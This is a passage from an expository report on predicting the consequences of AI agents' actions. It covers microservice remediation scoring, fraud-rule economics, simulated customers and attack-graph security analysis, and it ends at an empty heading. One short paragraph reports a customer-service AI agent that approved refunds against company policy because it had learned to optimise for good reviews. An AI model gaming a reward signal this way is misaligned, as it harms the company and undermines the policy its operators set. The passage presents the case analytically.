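*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system for repairing microservices that combines a dependency graph with a digital twin. When something breaks, a language model suggests several repairs, choosing from five types of action. GuardedAct simulates each repair and uses the result to decide whether to run it or pass it to a person.

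The twin consists of simple stand-ins for the real services. It replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the repair, and follows the effects along the graph for 60 simulated seconds. A service counts as degraded if its slowest 1% of requests become more than 50% slower, or if its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. The blast radius of an action a is then

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

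The sum covers every service s within three hops of the one the action changes. The weight w(s) is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the estimated probability that the action degrades it. Cai and colleagues stopped at three hops because, in a pilot study, services further away accounted for less than 2% of the degradation.

Suppose a restart would degrade three services, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, for 15, 30 and 60 seconds of a 60-second simulation. GuardedAct uses the fraction of time each service is degraded as its probability of degradation, so B = 1 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7. This combines probability and duration, which a record of effects should keep separate. A service that will certainly fail for 15 seconds gets the same score as one with a 25% chance of failing for the whole minute. Any harm that starts after the first minute scores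 zero.

The second formula combines the blast radius with how easily somebody could undo the action:

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / Bmax) × (1 − r(a))

RC is the rollback confidence, Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs under consideration, and r is a reversibility score between 0 and 1, which the researchers set for each type of action using 30 past recoveries. GuardedAct runs an action automatically if its RC is at least 0.6. A restart has an r of 0.10, so if its blast radius is half of Bmax, its RC is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and GuardedAct sends it to a person. A configuration rollback, which restores earlier settings, has an r of 0.90, so it runs automatically even if its blast radius equals Bmax, because its RC is then 1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.90.

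Rearranging the formula gives the largest blast radius at which each type of action still runs without a person:

| Type of action | r | Runs automatically up to |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | 0.10 | 44% of Bmax |
| Drain a service (stop sending it new work) | 0.20 | 50% of Bmax |
| Shift traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 57% of Bmax |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% of Bmax |
| Roll back a configuration | 0.90 | Always |

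Dividing by Bmax is a mistake, because it makes the score depend on the other candidates. If there is only one candidate, its blast radius is Bmax, and RC equals r however much damage the action would do. GuardedAct would then run a configuration rollback that takes down half the system, but refer a restart that disturbs almost nothing to a person. A bad alternative can also make an action look safe. A restart with a blast radius of 2 scores 0.10 if it is the only candidate. If the language model also suggests an action with a blast radius of 10, the same restart scores 0.82 and runs. Dividing by a fixed figure would solve this. GuardedAct already labels each action as low, medium or high risk by comparing it with 50 past incidents, but the formula for running an action doesn't use the label.

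A fixed r for each type of action is also crude, since how easily an action can be undone often depends on the circumstances. *POLAR* (2026) scores each action by the means available to undo it. An action with an exact inverse gets the full score, and one that can only be compensated for gets a lower score, depending on what is lost. If an action is reversible only under some condition, POLAR checks the condition and scores the action zero if it does not hold. Actions that permanently use something up or have effects outside the system also score zero.

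Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a benchmark application that imitates a social network and runs on 30 pods, the units that hold running copies of its services. They ran 500 trials, 100 for each of five faults: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, a bad setting and an erratic network link. Collateral damage is the share of previously unaffected services that got worse after the repair.

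| | Language model acts directly | Fixed rulebook | Five action types, no simulation | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64% | 66% | 78% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average time to recover | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions passed to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

The main result is a fall from 25.6% to 5.2%, but more than half of that improvement came from restricting the model to five types of action, which involves no prediction. The simulation and the threshold together account for the fall from 14.2% to 5.2%. Some of that may be due to the people who received 35% of the actions, since Cai and colleagues do not report what those people did with the actions. The simulation took only about eight seconds per action.

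Two of the paper's other results are hard to reconcile. Removing the rollback-confidence check lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to risky repairs causing new failures. But lowering the check's threshold from 0.9 to 0.3, which also lets more risky repairs through, raised recovery from 65% to 94%. Perhaps recovery peaks at a low threshold and drops sharply below it, but the paper does not show this.

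The researchers acknowledge that they assume a complete dependency graph when calculating the blast radius, that replayed measurements cannot capture everything that happens in a live system, and that they used one benchmark with five types of fault. They also assume that the diagnosis is good, but if it identifies the wrong service, GuardedAct may run a repair that is harmless in simulation and does not fix the fault.

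### When a small extra load has a large effect

The same action can be harmless in a quiet system and serious in a busy one, which is a good reason to replay recent traffic. The bank's call centre shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that it receives 1,800 calls a day and can handle 2,100. The stricter fraud rule blocks 2,000 more legitimate payments a day, and one in ten of those customers phones the bank, which adds 200 calls. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this example.)

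The number of calls rises by only 11%, and the centre can still handle all of them. But in a simple model of a queue, the average time that a caller spends waiting and talking is

W = 1 / (capacity − load)

Before the change, W is 1/(2,100 − 1,800), or 1/300 of a day, which is 4.8 minutes. Afterwards it is 1/(2,100 − 2,000), or 1/100 of a day, which is 14.4 minutes. The time triples because spare capacity falls to a third of what it was. A preview would list only the new rule, and a dependency graph would show at most that the call centre is affected.

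The 14.4-minute figure is not a realistic forecast, because the model assumes that calls arrive at random at the same average rate all day and night and treats the whole staff as one very fast worker. Real calls bunch together, so the centre could be overwhelmed at lunchtime even though its daily total is below capacity. But waiting times also climb steeply in more realistic models as the load approaches capacity.

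This makes the prediction very sensitive to errors in the number of calls. With 150 extra calls instead of 200, the average time would be 9.6 minutes, and with 250 it would be 28.8. If those two outcomes were equally likely, the expected time would be 19.2 minutes, although the expected number of extra calls would still be 200. Using only the best guess for the load therefore underestimates the expected time, so a consequence model should calculate the time for each plausible load and average the results.

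It also means that nobody can predict the combined effect of separate actions by adding up their individual effects. Suppose another agent at the bank proposes a change to the mobile app that would bring in 80 more calls a day. That change alone would raise the average time from 4.8 to 6.5 minutes. With both changes, the centre would receive 2,080 calls, and the average time would be 72 minutes. A check that compared each proposal with the present 1,800 calls would have predicted 14.4 minutes for the first and 6.5 for the second, and might well have approved both.

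## Financial and customer effects: losses, experiments and simulated customers

The simplest way to estimate a financial effect is to multiply how often something happens by what it costs each time. The bank's stricter fraud rule would stop 200 more frauds a day at $150 each, or $30,000 a day. This figure is an average, which works well for losses that recur in much the same form every day but badly for an action that costs nothing on most days and a very large amount on a few.

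### Average losses and the worst 1% of days

An analyst can estimate the range of losses by simulation. A program draws a number of incidents for one day, draws a cost for each, adds up the costs, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. It draws incidents with a shared cause together because they are not independent. The share of totals above a given amount estimates the probability that a day's loss will exceed that amount.

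Two figures summarize the bad end of the list. Value at risk at the 99% level is the smallest amount x for which

P(loss ≤ x) ≥ 0.99

so the loss stays within x on at least 99 days in 100. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss over the worst 1% of days, which in the simulation means the average of the 100 largest totals.

Suppose a shop is considering two changes to an agent that pays refunds. Change A makes the agent overpay slightly, which costs $1,000 every day. Change B usually costs nothing, but on one day in 200 the agent pays a whole batch twice and loses $200,000. (These numbers are invented.)

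| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily loss | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Value at risk, 99% | $1,000 | $0 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | $1,000 | $100,000 |

Under B, the worst 1% of days are two days in every 200. One costs $200,000 and the other nothing, so the expected shortfall is $100,000. B looks like the safer change when measured by value at risk, because the double payment happens on fewer than 1% of days and value at risk doesn't measure the size of losses that rare. A common shortcut for expected shortfall is to average every loss at or above the value at risk. This fails for B because its value at risk is zero, so the shortcut averages all the days and gives $1,000.

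Expected shortfall only helps if the simulation includes the double payment, and the shop's own records may not contain one. A 30-day trial of B would miss the bad day 86% of the time (0.995^30), and a full year would miss it 16% of the time. For rare losses, the shop has to rely on other firms' incidents, sandbox tests, or people working out what could go wrong.

### The fraud rule's daily balance

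Here is the calculation for the bank's rule on an average day. All the numbers are invented.

| Effect on the bank | Calculation | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds stopped | 200 × $150 | +$30,000 |
| Fees lost on blocked payments | 1.5% of $100,000 | −$1,500 |
| Extra phone calls | 200 × $8 | −$1,600 |
| Customers lost | 20 × $300 | −$6,000 |
| Net gain | | +$20,900 |

The bank can measure some of these figures fairly well. It knows its fee rate and can work out what a call costs, though the $8 leaves out the longer wait for everyone else in the queue. It can count the calls if staff record why people phone, and it can use past payments to estimate how many frauds the rule would stop and how many payments it would block. But the 20 lost customers and the $300 each are guesses, because people rarely say why they stopped using a card, and the $300 is profit the bank would have earned over several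 years.

Those guesses matter more than anything else on the cost side. Without them, the rule gains $26,900 a day. Losing 90 customers a day, or 4.5% of the blocked payments, would wipe out that gain, while the table assumes 20, or 1%. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) cites a 2015 report in which 32% of shoppers with declined cards stopped shopping at the merchant and another 26% cut back. These figures are about shoppers leaving a merchant, not giving up a card, so they do not show that 4.5% is likely, but they make it hard to rule out.

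The $300 value for each lost customer could also be too low. FICO's *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders* reports that about 75% of the value of wrongly declined payments came from the highest-spending fifth of accounts. The article promotes FICO's fraud detection software, but heavy spenders do make more payments that a rule could block. If the lost customers were worth $600 each, the net gain would fall to $14,900.

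The largest figure in the table depends on who pays for fraud. If shops would have paid for half of the losses, the bank would save only $15,000, and its net gain would be $5,900. The figure for lost fees may be too high, because some people try again and succeed. The 2017 paper assumes that half of the sales go through on a second attempt. If those sales went through on the bank's own cards, it would lose $750 in fees instead of $1,500.

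*A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) describes a cost model that counts a missed fraud as the full amount of the payment, but a false alarm as only the cost of contacting the cardholder. Such a model would leave out lost fees and lost customers, which make up $7,500 of the rule's $9,100 in daily costs. An agent that used it would tend to choose fraud rules that are too strict.

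The cost of a wrongful refusal also depends on whether the firm can replace the business it turned away. In the credit example in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025), a lender that turns down a good borrower usually lends to somebody else, so it loses only the difference in profit between the two loans. A bank that wrongly blocks a card payment loses the whole fee, because blocking it does not bring in another customer's payment.

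### What past records leave out

To replace the guess of 20 lost customers, the bank could count how many customers left after it blocked their payments last year. But these customers already differed from others before the bank blocked anything. They may have spent more, travelled more or opened their accounts more recently, any of which could affect whether they stay. American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* reports research by Fiserv, a payments technology company, which put monthly spending at around $850 on cards that had never been wrongly declined. Comparing that figure with spending on other cards would not isolate the effect of the declines.

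The same article quotes an estimate by Javelin, a research firm, that American card issuers wrongly declined $118 billion of payments a year, compared with about $9 billion of fraud in retail. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the value of the payments and the second is a loss. Many of those cardholders paid with another card.

Past records also don't show what would have happened if the bank had allowed the cases it blocked, which researchers call the selective labels problem. As *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out, a bank that records every blocked case as fraud will train its next model on the previous model's errors, because some of those cases were legitimate. For card payments, the bank can ask cardholders whether a blocked payment was theirs, but not all of them reply.

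*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with a harder version of the problem, in which people also change their behaviour in response to the model. Even the payments the bank accepts under the new rule may then differ from those it accepted under the old one.

One remedy is to make some decisions at random. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that an insurer may never learn what fraud looks like if it investigates only the claims that its model rates most suspicious. It proposes picking claims at random instead, with more suspicious claims more likely to be picked.

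The bank could do something similar by letting through a random 1% of the extra payments that the new rule would block. That would be 22 payments a day, about two of them fraudulent, and would cost $300 a day. After a month the bank could follow up 660 payments, enough to estimate the number of frauds the rule stops each day to within about 50. The cost would be small compared with the $30,000 a day that depends on the answer.

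### Experiments on real customers

In a randomized experiment, a company randomly chooses which customers get a change, so those who get it and those who don't should otherwise be alike. BusinessThink's *How a bank text message reduces high-cost credit card transactions* describes an experiment that a large Australian bank ran on 325,195 credit card accounts between October 2017 and October 2018. One group got an automated message immediately after each high-cost transaction, and the other did not. The researchers first used a year of earlier data to confirm that the groups were equivalent. The messages reduced the number of high-cost transactions.

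The same design could measure how many customers the fraud rule drives away. Whenever the new rule flagged a payment that the present rule would allow, a program would decide at random whether to block it. Suppose 5% of these customers would close their accounts within six months anyway, and a block raises that to 6%. The bank would need about 8,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 2,000 legitimate payments a day to divide between the groups, it could enrol them in about eight days, but would then have to wait six months for the result.

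Experiments can also be inconclusive when effects are small. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, studied 67 comparisons from past marketing experiments at a large online retailer. (An A/B test is a randomized comparison of two versions of something, such as a web page.) They estimate that if the company had run each test twice, both runs would have shown an effect in the same direction only 69% of the time.

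### Language models that play customers

Several companies and research groups now use language models to simulate customers. A program gives the model a description of a person, shows it a proposed change, asks what the person would do, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of people. The description can be a few invented traits or a long record of someone's behaviour. In *Large-Scale ChatBot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations* (2026), each simulated reply to a company's chatbot depends on the chatbot's last message, general instructions with examples of real customers' phrasing, the customer's history, and sometimes an added mood or personality. A simulation takes far less time than a six-month experiment and doesn't bother real customers, and the same simulated customer can react to both versions of a change without remembering the other.

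Das (2026), in *Posterior Twins*, presents a commercial product of this kind. Das works for Twinning Labs, which sells it. The test used 226 held-out items from a collection of about 210 studies, in which people had answered questions on ordered scales. Das scored nine systems on two measures:

- Modal accuracy compares the system's most common answer with the most common human answer. A prediction that is one step off on a seven-point scale scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.
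- Wasserstein distance measures how far the simulated answers would have to move to match the human ones. If 10% of the answers are two steps too high and the rest are right, the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Lower is better.

Twinning Labs' Alpha version had the lowest distance, at 1.16. GPT-5.4, the best general-purpose model on this measure, had a distance of 2.59. But Alpha had the lowest modal accuracy of all nine systems, at 0.705. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest, at 0.770, with a distance of 2.87. Distance matters more to a bank that wants to know how many customers would react badly, so Alpha's result is potentially useful.

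It is weak evidence for buying the product, though. Das gives no error ranges, which matters with 226 items and four versions of the company's own system to choose from. The distance formula does not adjust for the length of each scale, so a few items with long scales could strongly influence the average. Most importantly, the test left out the "memory" built from a client's customer records, which is the product's main selling point. Das says this memory is designed to improve the forecasts, but reports no measurement of whether it does.

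An independent test of the same idea had disappointing results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated versions of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
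|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy of 0.748 is not much higher than the 0.629 that random answers score. Das's modal accuracy is a different measure, but it also gives credit for near misses, so scores around 0.75 may be less impressive than they look. The long questionnaires improved the correlation, which measures whether people who gave high answers had twins who did too, but 0.197 is still low. For estimating the average answer, the twins were about as accurate as a survey of ten people.

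These were mostly survey questions, but the bank needs to know whether people leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations at a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a model read the messages so far and wrote the customer's next one. Another model classified both that message and the real one.

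For people who went on to buy, the simulated messages were close to the real ones. For people who did not, only 13.5% of simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of real ones, and the share in which the customer was still weighing up the purchase was nearly twice as high as in reality. Telling the model that it could lose interest did not fix this, because it made the simulated eventual buyers too reluctant. If the bank's figure of 20 lost customers had come from a simulation like this, the real number could well be higher.

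Hut and Masoero tested whether simulated customers could reproduce the results of their 67 past tests. For each test, they built 1,000 simulated customers, each based on a real customer who had taken part, and showed them both versions. The predicted effects were much too large. The predicted direction was right 70% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing that the new version would do better. Because the simulation also leaned towards positive forecasts, they do not consider this clear evidence that it could tell good changes from bad ones.

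Correcting the simulation with data from before each test, when both groups saw the same page, reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77 on 16 of the tests. Most of the real effects were small, though, so predicting no effect at all would probably have scored well too.

Simulations can also underestimate an effect. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used headline experiments from the news site Upworthy and found that a language model's uncorrected answers recovered only 39% of the human effect. A firm therefore can't correct its simulations by reducing every forecast by a standard amount.

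Persson and colleagues show that a correction learned from human data can recover the true average effect if two conditions hold. First, given a customer's traits and simulated response, knowing which version the customer saw must not improve the prediction of the real response. Second, the relationship between simulated and real responses must be the same in the new test as in the data used for the correction. A firm can partly check these conditions on old experiments, but it cannot confirm them for a new kind of change, where simulation would be most useful, without data from real customers.

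Training a model on behaviour seems to work better than asking it to imagine a customer. Jung and An (2026) also used Upworthy's experiments in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*. They gave a fairly small language model 2,892 pairs of headlines and asked which it would click. It picked the winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, partly because it favoured headlines with question marks, which real readers clicked less. After training on real clicks from earlier experiments, the same model was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far larger model without that training, was right 72.1% of the time.

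Jung and An work for the company Sigmine, but they fixed their main comparisons before running them and published several results that did not favour their method. Training a model to predict which news stories people would click gave no clear advantage over asking a model that had the reader's history. No text-only method did much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video. The headline test was easier than most business decisions because Jung and An kept only pairs with a statistically clear winner.

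The bank could train a model in the same way on what customers did after past declines. But Upworthy assigned its headlines at random, and the bank did not randomly choose whose payments to block. Even a small randomized experiment would measure the effect of this rule and provide better training data for predicting the effect of the next one.

For now, simulated customers are more useful for suggesting what might go wrong than for estimating how often. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve studies run for companies and presents the results as hypotheses to test on people. In one study, about 98% of simulated visitors to a professional networking site reached the sign-up page, but only about 1% said they would register. Many worried about how the site would check and store their identity documents. A company could act on that worry without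 relying on the 1% figure as an estimate of how many real visitors would register.

The results of such studies can depend heavily on how the customers are described. In another of the twelve, simulated clients compared two revisions of a contract letter. With detailed client descriptions, the revision that changed both payment and liability terms won by 17 percentage points over the one that changed only liability terms. Without them, it lost by about 16 points, though the prompts also differed in other ways.

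### Harm that the total leaves out

The rule would block about 60,000 legitimate payments a month, which could mean one refusal each for 60,000 people or ten each for 6,000. The bank would lose the same fees and still gain $20,900 in either case, but someone whose card fails ten times in a month may have trouble buying food or fuel, especially if other banks refuse them too.

Refusals affect some groups more than others. According to PYMNTS's *Payment Declines Hit Gen Z Harder Than Any Other Generation*, the share of consumers who had had a payment declined in the past month rose by 15% between November 2024 and November 2025, but by 50% among the youngest adults. Not all of those declines were mistakes, but a consequence model could output the number of refusals per person and per group alongside the total in dollars, and the bank could limit those numbers regardless of how much money further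 refusals would save.

Privacy is harder to put into the calculation, because using data in a way that customers would have refused may never cost the firm anything, whereas a data leak eventually leads to bills and fines. If the bank's agent used customers' locations or browsing history to improve the rule, it might block fewer legitimate payments, and every line in the table could look better. Customers would lose privacy, mostly without knowing it. Simulating customers raises the same issue. The chatbot study described earlier, for example, puts people's past conversations and transactions into the model's instructions.

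Lost trust costs money, but the amount varies from one mistake to the next. Fortune's article about customer support bots covers wrong answers from bots at Cursor and Air Canada. In it, Sanketh Balakrishna of the software company Datadog says customers could lose confidence if they know their only support is an error-prone AI. A customer who has already lost confidence may leave after a mistake that another customer would forgive. The bank's assumption that 1% of blocks lose a customer could therefore be right in the first month and too low by the sixth.

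Some errors never lead to customer complaints. According to an early 2026 CNBC report relayed by the Romanian news outlet Știrile ProTV, IBM found a customer service AI agent approving refunds that broke company policy. Because these approvals earned positive reviews, the agent had begun to optimize for good reviews instead of following the policy. The account includes no figures or company name, so it is useful mainly as an illustration.

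In the refund case, customers saw every error but had no reason to complain, because the errors were in their favour. This is a counterexample to the argument in a Fortune commentary (2026) that failures are immediate and visible when customers deal with an agent directly. A consequence model that measured customer effects by satisfaction would have correctly predicted that each refund would please someone, and would have counted that as a benefit. To find the problem, the firm would have had to compare a sample of refunds with its policy.

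The other example comes from John Bruggeman, the security chief of the technology company CBTS. A drinks maker's AI system did not recognize new holiday labels and treated them as a sign of an error, so it kept ordering more production. The company was left with several hundred thousand surplus cans. A check on individual orders might have passed every one while the total grew each day, as with a large payment split into small ones.

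Ordering stock is difficult for AI agents because goods arrive long after they are ordered. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the Beer Game, a classic management exercise in which a retailer orders stock for 25 rounds, with delayed deliveries and a shift in demand. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the total cost ranged from 19,400 to 56,100 depending on the agent's setup. The setup with the lowest cost, in which several copies of the model discuss each decision, had the highest cost of the nine setups with GPT-4.1. Both models are older, but the reversal suggests that a firm should test the exact agent it plans to use.

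Starbucks used an AI tool to count milk, syrup and other supplies in its shops, where staff could catch mistakes by comparing the count with the shelf. According to Fortune (2026), the company dropped the tool after nine months, following reports that its counts were inaccurate.

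## Security effects: new exposure and opponents who adapt

Fraudsters and hackers try to defeat the changes a bank makes, while few customers do, even if they react in ways the bank dislikes. Attackers choose their response after seeing what the bank has done, so the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to what happens after a change, even if the bank counted those attacks correctly.

Security effects are unusually hard to undo, since withdrawing access does not bring back data that somebody has already copied. A bank can replace a leaked card number but not a customer's date of birth. Unlike an outage, a new security gap causes no visible trouble by itself. Its immediate effect is exposure, a new opportunity for someone to do harm, and the harm may come months later or never.

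### Why past frequencies mislead

Risk analysts often multiply the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by the damage it would do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that this method works for earthquakes, which strike regardless of who has prepared, but not for attackers who may know what the defender expects. Suppose a defender's experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking skips the top two, because the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. The attacks the experts considered most likely therefore have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the defender thinks would work best, even a random ranking turns out to be correct.

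Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker's plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against one plan or lightly against both, and might protect only against B because it is more likely to work. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it wouldn't. In this example, protecting against both plans saves 576,000 lives on average, while protecting only against B saves 540,000. The defender's 60% estimate was correct, but the defender didn't account for what the attacker could learn before choosing.

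Brown and Cox recommend considering every set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, and choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The choice depends heavily on which possibilities the defender includes. A bank that assumed the worst about every proposed change would approve very few. The method is more useful when the bank applies the same pessimism to leaving things as they are.

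Hostile input can mislead consequence models, so they need protection too. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this risk for trained predictors.

### Comparing exposure before and after a change

It is often possible to work out what an attacker could do, though predicting what they will do is hard. The basic method is to list what an outsider can reach before the change, list what they could reach after it, and compare the two.

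Some tools already predict what new access a change to a permission policy or network would allow. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes one check that compares an edited permission policy with the existing one and highlights any statement that grants new access, and another that looks for public access. Batfish's *Introduction to Forwarding Change Validation* shows how to compare which machines can reach one another before and after a planned network change. Network tools like this rely on a model of how routers interpret their settings, so they can be wrong if the real software behaves differently.

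Checking permissions one at a time can miss a danger that several create together, which is why *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats security as a property of the combination. An attack graph represents such combinations. Its nodes are typically machines or accounts, and its links are steps an attacker could take from one to another. Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, define each step a by its preconditions, pre(a), and by the facts it makes true, post⁺(a), and false, post⁻(a). If s is the set of facts that hold now, the step is possible when s contains everything in pre(a). Afterwards the facts are

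s′ = (s − post⁻(a)) ∪ post⁺(a)

A program starts with what an outsider already has, applies every possible step, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. *SPEAR* (2025) combines such steps with a map of network connections so that a defender can ask what would happen if the network were set up differently.

Suppose the bank's agent wants to test its fraud rule on past payments, and proposes letting a reporting server read the backup store, which holds a copy of the customer database. The graph has five nodes: the internet, a web server, the reporting server, the backup store and the customer database. The table gives the chance that an attacker who has reached the start of each link gets across it within a year. (These numbers are invented.)

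| Link | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Internet to web server | 5% | 5% |
| Web server to customer database | 2% | 2% |
| Web server to reporting server | 20% | 20% |
| Reporting server to backup store | 0% | 100% |

Before the change, an outsider's chance of getting the customer records is 5% × 2%, or 0.1%. After it, there are two routes from the web server to the records. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.98 × 0.80), or 21.6%, and the outsider's overall chance is 5% × 21.6%, or about 1.1%. The change raises the risk roughly elevenfold, although the new permission is not public and involves only two internal systems. The agent could avoid the increase by asking for a copy of the past payments without names or card numbers.

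The percentages are the weakest part of this calculation because they depend on attackers, but the elevenfold increase doesn't depend on the 5%, since every route starts with the web server. A comparison can therefore be more reliable than either total, as long as the change doesn't also make the bank a more attractive target.

An attack graph contains only the steps somebody has thought of. Podder and colleagues limit theirs to known vulnerabilities and treat the system's settings as fixed during the analysis. The bank has a good reason to stop the change if the graph shows a new route to customer records, but such a route may exist even if the graph doesn't show it.

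### Rehearsing the response to an attack

Attack graphs are also useful once an attack is under way and the defender has to decide what to repair first. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, published in August, developed an agent that uses a digital twin in two ways. Simulation is quick and leaves out most details, and the agent uses it to choose which server to repair next. Emulation runs real commands on replicas of the servers, and the agent uses it to test how to repair the chosen one. The process has four steps:

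1. A language model reads the logs and alerts and infers which techniques the attacker used. It does this ten times, and the agent keeps the techniques that appear in more than half of the answers.
2. The agent takes a map of dependencies from the twin and repeatedly tests those techniques on each link. The results provide the probabilities in an attack graph.
3. The agent simulates how the attack would spread under different orders of repair, and picks the order with the lowest expected cost. In the paper's example, a server that connects two compromised parts of the network comes first.
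4. The language model suggests recovery actions for that server, and the agent tries them on the twin. An action that cannot run gets an infinite cost, which rules it out. Otherwise its cost is the time it takes. The agent uses the outcome to update its estimate of what still needs repair.

The researchers further trained a fairly small language model, with 14 billion parameters, on 68,000 incidents and responses. They tested the agent on a twin with five servers, using three attacks that compromised three, four and five servers, with 50 runs per method. They compared it with four leading models of the time (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) and two earlier methods, IRCopilot and LLM-IR. In the first test, every method was given the new agent's order of repair, so the methods differed only in how they repaired each server.

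| Method | Incidents fully recovered |
|---|---|
| New agent | About 90% |
| Four leading models | Below 75% |
| IRCopilot and LLM-IR | 50% to 65% |

The new agent's recovery actions also took 15.1% less time to run than those of the leading models. In a second test, where the two earlier methods also had to choose the order of repair, their recovery actions took on average more than twice as long as the new agent's.

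LLM-IR plans ahead in a similar way but does not test its actions on a twin, so the gap between 50–65% and 90% is decent evidence that rehearsal helps, though it probably overstates how much. The researchers ran the final tests on the same twin the agent had rehearsed on, so an action that worked in rehearsal faced nearly the same conditions in the test, whereas a real network would differ from its twin. The recovery times also leave out planning, running the language model and testing on the twin, so they do not show that a company would resume operations sooner.

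Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong inference about the attacker makes the attack graph inaccurate. Wrong inferences could be frequent with less common tactics. Their model's reports that an attacker had gained higher privileges on a machine were correct 38% of the time, compared with 94% for reports that the attacker had run malicious code. The model's estimates could also leave it unclear which servers needed repair. In the attack that compromised three servers, it gave each of the other two servers only a 58% chance of being safe.

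### When the defence interrupts the service

Gao and colleagues score actions by time, with a penalty for leaving important servers waiting, so an action that restores a server quickly scores well even if it cuts off the server's users. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues also measured the interruption in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026). They ran 134 two-hour attacks on a network of 37 virtual machines, many of which had simulated staff who sent emails and opened files. The defender could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Each machine had ratings for the importance of keeping its data secret and intact and keeping the machine available. The penalty for shutting down a machine was its full availability rating for as long as it was off, and the penalty for blocking its traffic was half that.

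An automated attacker used one of two strategies. The guided version took the fastest path to a payroll machine, and the exploratory version roamed more widely. These are the average costs with simulated staff present, with the part due to lost service in brackets:

| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 (0) | 10,875 (0) |
| Human operators | 2,956 (815) | 2,875 (1,069) |
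| Fixed rule: act on every sign of attack | 9,525 (8,046) | 12,157 (10,107) |
| Best trained agent | 5,812 (4,157) | 8,597 (5,565) |

Against the guided attacker, the fixed rule roughly halved the damage from the attack but did so much damage itself that doing nothing would have led to less than a third of the total damage. False alarms were a large part of the problem. Without the simulated staff, whose ordinary work set off alerts, the rule's total damage fell to 4,721. The best trained agent had trained in a simulator that included false and missed alerts. An otherwise identical agent trained without them shut far more down, and its total damage was 13,205.

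Whether to use the best trained agent depends on who is attacking. Based on the averages in the table, it beats doing nothing only if the chance of facing the exploratory attacker is above about 56%. The human operators did well against both attackers, mainly because they ignored more false alarms, but only five people took part. The figures also depend on the ratings, which put a high value on availability. If availability didn't matter, the agent that shut down the most would usually be the best choice.

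Interruptions can be more serious where computers control physical equipment. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained defenders for a small industrial network with two water tanks. The defenders' main tool is a reset, which reboots a machine and renews its credentials but can temporarily disrupt operations. They penalized resets but left operational safety for later work.

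A defensive response can also create new exposure. Podder and colleagues studied a simulated chemical plant in which staff respond to faults with steps such as opening a diagnostic connection or switching equipment to maintenance mode. They found a route to a critical failure only when they analysed these safety responses together with the attacks and faults. A consequence model should therefore treat a defensive response as another action and compare exposure before and after it.

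### How the fraud rule loses its value

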